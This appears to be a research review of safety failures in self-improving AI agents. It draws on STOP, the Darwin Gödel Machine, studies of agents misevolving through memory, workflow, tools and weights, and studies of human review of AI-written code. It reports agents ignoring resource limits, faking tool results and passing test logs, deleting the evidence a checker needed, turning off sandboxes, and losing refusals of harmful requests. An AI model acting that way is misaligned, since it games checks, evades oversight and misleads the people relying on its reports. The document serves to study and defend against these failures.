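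In STOP, Zelikman and colleagues first wrote limits into the seed improver's code on how often a program could call the model and the scoring function. When they did not strictly enforce these limits, most programs complied at first, but selection came to favour programs that broke them. Other rewrites left the limits out to simplify the code, and at least one program tried to give itself a larger budget. In response, the researchers moved the limits from the improver's code to the description of the utility function.

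A flaw in the score explains the accuracy figures above 1,000% mentioned earlier. The formula for the parity puzzle divided the number of correct predictions by the number of test strings, and badly formatted answers made it count more than ten correct predictions per string. A valid solution cannot score above 100%, so a search that keeps the highest-scoring solution would always choose the faulty one.

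### An agent that disabled its own test

Sakana AI and a university laboratory, which built the Darwin Gödel Machine together, met the same problem when they asked the system to stop making false claims. With very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result instead of using the tool. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that produced a log showing that tests had passed, though it had never run them, and later took the log as evidence that its code worked.

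*Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an attempt to have the system fix this problem itself. Over 150 iterations, the researchers scored each new agent on three SWE-bench tasks. An agent could earn up to one point per task for avoiding false claims of tool use, and up to one more for using tools in every call to the model.

One agent averaged 1.67 points out of 2 through genuine improvements, including better records of tool use and a step that deleted invented results. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, but it had not solved the underlying problem. Against explicit instructions, it had removed the information that the scoring program needed to detect false claims. A rule that picked the highest score would have chosen this agent over the first.

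The agents could not see the checking code. The researchers found that cheating was more frequent when agents could see it, though they give no rates. Hiding the code did not fully protect the check, because an agent could still edit the records the check relied on. Three tasks are too few to show how often such cheating would occur elsewhere. In their main coding experiments, the researchers found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour.

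### Selection without intent

STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine both favour programs with high scores, and neither can tell why a score is high. One can write a program's score as

$$S = V + E$$

where $V$ is what the program earns by doing the intended work and $E$ is what it gains by exploiting a flaw or ignoring a limit. Selecting for a high $S$ rewards a gain in $E$ exactly as much as an equal gain in $V$.

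Even a rare exploit is likely to turn up in a long search. At GPT-4's rate of 0.42%, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent proposals turns off the sandbox is

$$1 - 0.9958^n$$

This comes to about 34% for 100 proposals and more than 98% for 1,000. If turning off the sandbox raised the score, the search would tend to keep that version and build on it. This could happen without any intent to escape, since the model could have made the change by mistake or to make the code run faster, which was the reason given in the comments.

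These results are therefore weak evidence that the models had hidden goals. But they mean that a developer who somehow proved a model had no such goals would still have to guard against exploits.

### Memory, workflow, tools and weights

More generally, an agent may become more willing to carry out harmful requests as it improves at ordinary work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested this separately for changes to an agent's memory, workflow, tools and weights.

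In the memory experiment, the researchers let a coding agent work on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and save strategies from its attempts. In the workflow experiment, they used 20 rounds of automated search to improve how a system solved short programming problems. Neither set of tasks involved harmful code. The researchers then tested both systems on RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for harmful programs.

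| What changed | Model | Refused before | Refused after | Refused after a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6% with the new memory and from 54.4% to 83.1% with the new workflow. Adding a reminder restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals in each case. The memory agent's reminder was to treat its saved strategies as references rather than rules, and the workflow's was to consider safety when it combined answers.

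The workflow result casts doubt on the claim that people can tell what a scaffold will do by reading it. The improved workflow made three attempts at a problem and had the model choose the best, which looked harmless. On harmful requests, however, the model could choose a detailed, working malicious program over a crude imitation. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine also learned to make several attempts and choose among them, but the benchmarks that guided that system measured only coding skill.

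Memory could also mislead agents about what users wanted. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback on them. In one, a medical agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths, because its records linked reassurance with success. The models acted against the interests of users or companies in 71.8% of cases on average, and in none when they had no memory. The researchers wrote these histories to be misleading, so the figure shows how easily memory can mislead a model but doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

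In a more natural setting, a simulation of customer service, the agent's behaviour was stable for the first 50 of 100 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. The safety test had only ten questions, but the result suggests that a single experience can make an agent unsafe after it has passed such a test.

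The tool experiments mainly measured how often agents behaved unsafely, rather than how much their safety declined. In each of 25 cases, an agent received a harmless task for which it might build a tool, then a similar task in which a flaw in the tool could cause harm. On average, the eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. An agent that wrote new code for every task might make many of the same mistakes, so it is unclear how much of this risk comes from reusing tools.

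Agents were also poor at judging whether other people's code was safe. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools, even the most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time. When instructed to check for safety first, it refused 69.0% of the time.

Changes to weights also reduced safety. In most of these experiments, models trained themselves on tasks they had generated, and every model became less safe. Safety, measured every 10 training steps, declined gradually rather than collapsing suddenly as it had in the customer-service simulation. One computer-using agent avoided phishing websites before it trained itself but not afterwards. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

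Two self-trained coding models from the same family also refused fewer requests on RedCode-Gen, so of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to directly comparing changes to scaffolds with changes to weights. It cannot show which is worse, because the self-trained models differed from the models in the table in size (7 and 14 billion weights, against 72 and 480 billion), in initial refusal rate, and in the tasks used to improve them. A fair comparison would raise one model's score on the same tasks by the same amount, once by changing its scaffold and once by training it, and then give both versions the same safety tests.

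The study shows that freezing a model's weights is not enough to preserve its safety. It also partly supports the view that scaffold changes are easier to undo. Deleting an agent's memory brings back its earlier behaviour, whereas extra training only partly repaired the changed weights. However, a developer could still restore a saved copy of the original weights.

### When a tested program becomes unsafe

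An agent can also become unsafe after passing all its tests, even if nobody edits it again. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the developers of Hyperagents, studied this with small programs that decide whether an agent may take an action. The original program checks for permission every time. A language model then rewrites it over several generations to make the checks more efficient or the code clearer, and is instructed to obey every permission rule.

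A program can make fewer permission checks by storing a permission and reusing it, checking again only when the user's access token changes. If the service later lets people borrow permissions from colleagues, a colleague can withdraw a permission without changing the user's token. The program will then act without permission, even though its code hasn't changed since it passed.

Zhang and colleagues introduced changes of this kind after four generations of rewriting, in 72 separate runs. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimized, 22 became unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to fail in a different way, by not carrying out permitted actions, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. The original programs also stayed correct in every run, because they still performed their checks.

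In another set of runs, where the rules did not change, none of the programs selected from GPT-5.6 Sol's edits was unsafe, while those selected from Qwen3 Coder's edits were unsafe in 479 of 792 generations. A model that edits reliably under known rules can thus still produce programs that fail when the rules change.

The study also supports the explanation based on selection. In one group of runs on tasks that required a user's consent, programs went from safe to unsafe 61 times, and in 60 of those cases the edit also made the program cheaper to run. But Qwen's programs also became unsafe when the researchers asked only for clearer code and ignored cost when choosing between versions. Poor editing can therefore cause failures even when the score does not favor them.

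### Why a known failure can keep running

Finding a failure does not stop it unless the finding affects which programs the system selects. Zhang and colleagues tested this using parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and of OpenEvolve, another system that keeps an archive of programs. They changed the permission rules partway through 48 runs. One version of the system continued to rank archived programs by their old scores, while the other retested them and updated the scores. The table shows how many runs had selected an unsafe program after 60 edits.

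| Tests used to judge the result | Old scores | Updated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Main tests, including the new rules | 22 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Independent tests with new combinations of events | 25 of 48 | 3 of 48 |

On the main tests, the same 22 unsafe programs were still in place after 100 edits, even though every affected archive contained a correct program. In one run, a program from iteration 3 kept its old score of 0.108 although its current score was zero and correct programs from iterations 9 and 13 were available. When the researchers updated the scores, the system switched to the program from iteration 13 before the model had written any new code.

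The three remaining failures came from gaps in the tests. One program, for example, detected a permission change while handling one request but did not apply it to another request whose permission it had already stored. An experiment with Casbin, an existing open-source permission system, gave a similar result. In that experiment, 12 of 24 runs ended up unsafe with old scores, and none did with current tests.

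A common rule for handling rejected edits can also keep a failed program running. If $w_g$ is the program that runs after generation $g$, and $A_g$ is the set of programs that pass the current tests, the rule is

$$w_g = \begin{cases} \text{best program in } A_g & \text{if any program passes} \\ w_{g-1} & \text{if none does} \end{cases}$$

Keeping the old program after a failed upgrade makes sense only if the old program has not itself failed. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 42 failed programs to repair. In 14 cases across the two models, neither of the proposed repairs passed. Keeping the failed program left all 14 unsafe, while returning to the original program made all 14 safe.

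### Testing what runs

A self-improving system has to choose which program to run and which to edit next. Zhang and colleagues tested the two choices separately in the 72 runs where the permission rules changed.

| Which program had to pass the current tests? | Runs that ended unsafe |
|---|---|
| Neither | 22 of 72 |
| Only the one being edited | 22 of 72 |
| Only the one about to run | 0 of 72 |
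| Both | 0 of 72 |

Safety depended on testing the program about to run. On the independent tests, two runs were unsafe when only that program was checked, compared with 23 when nothing had to pass a check. The model could work on unsafe code without causing unauthorized actions, as long as a separate check decided what to run. This is good evidence for separating the part of a system that proposes changes from the part that accepts them.

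How quickly a failure ended depended on which program the model edited. In another experiment, weaker models had six generations to repair 42 failed programs. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models had edited the failed code, compared with one when they had started again from the original. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder. Stronger models repaired nearly all the programs by editing the failed code, but users still needed protection during the repairs.

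Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, provides that protection if the earlier version passes the current tests. Some programs that had passed the old tests failed after the rules changed, so restoring the latest approved version could bring back a fault. If no version passes, the system can pause until one does.

Self-improvement still reduced running costs under these safeguards. Across 288 sets of matched runs, full testing from the start and tested rollback both ended with correct programs that cost over 43% less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of testing. With testing included, rollback still saved about 35% if each version handled 100 batches of work before the next revision, but if each version handled only one batch, testing cost more than the improvements saved.

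Safety was easier to maintain in this experiment than it would be for a general-purpose agent, because the experiment began with correct programs, exact rules and tests that judged each action correctly. The models that edited the programs also did not change, so nothing became better at editing itself. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the process with agents that handled airline and retail customers, rewriting for efficiency did not increase attempts at unauthorized actions. There were 16 in 168 trials before the rewriting and 14 after. The failures may therefore be more typical of programs that store permissions than of agents in general.

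### Checks the agent cannot reach

Tests protect people only if the agent cannot weaken them. STOP's resource limits were easy to remove when they were part of the code being revised. *Darwin Gödel Machine* suggests including a component that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system, but leaves this idea to future research.

Such a part would have to protect the evidence as well as the scoring program. In the experiment on false claims, the agent's own code produced the records that the hidden check read, so the agent did not need to alter the check itself. If separate software had recorded every tool use, the agent could not have removed the evidence by editing its own code. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research that makes the same distinction between interfering with a reward function and interfering with its inputs.

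Written instructions are a weaker protection. They made no measurable difference to how often GPT-4 turned off its sandbox, but partly restored refusals in the experiments on memory and workflow. The instruction to inspect outside code had a much larger effect, but the model still accepted almost a third of the malicious projects. Shao and colleagues also recommend, but did not test, scanning each new tool for flaws and having a second model check it again before reuse.

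The Darwin Gödel Machine experiment ran its agents in isolated sandboxes with time limits and little network access, and logged every change. The evidence is clearest for the log, which Sakana AI credits with exposing the agent that disabled its own test. The other precautions may have prevented harm, but the experiment did not include a comparison without them.

### Whether people can keep up

A log of changes helps only if someone reads it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers had a small number of agents and a particular reason to inspect the top-scoring one. Most evidence about review at larger scale comes from ordinary software development, where people usually request the changes.

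*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set out to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before it is added to the shared code. The company reached its goal after ten months, and by then it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

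Each reviewer then had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the additional ones tended to be larger. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Together with the heavier workload, this suggests that people were checking less, although a reviewer may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment.

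The company did not have to reverse or repair a larger share of its changes afterwards. Automated review may have made up for the loss of human attention, or the company may have noticed fewer of its mistakes. Reversal and repair rates also would not reveal a change that worked as intended but weakened a safeguard. He and colleagues studied a single company with unlimited access to AI tools, so results may differ at other companies.

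AI-written code can also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. If the number of changes doubled and each took 11.8% more rounds, reviewers would face about 2.24 times as many rounds. They could cope by skipping some changes, and the same paper cites research that found many AI-generated pull requests received no review.

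*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines leading open-source AI projects, where the code is closer to self-improvement. Code output had risen, while human reviewers made fewer comments per line. The comment rate was far lower still for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. The paper also quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

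Reviewers may gradually become less able to judge the code they do read. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI assistance understood the library less well afterward and were worse at reading and debugging code.

Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors select pieces of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If they could not, work on that piece would stop until they could. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release products. The proposal does not require anyone to explain why a model behaves as it does, since even experts often cannot.

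Because auditors would examine only a sample, they would be better at finding careless teams than dangerous edits. If a team did not understand half of its work, five random audits would reveal this about 97% of the time. But if auditors examined 5% of all contributions, they would have a 95% chance of missing any given harmful edit.
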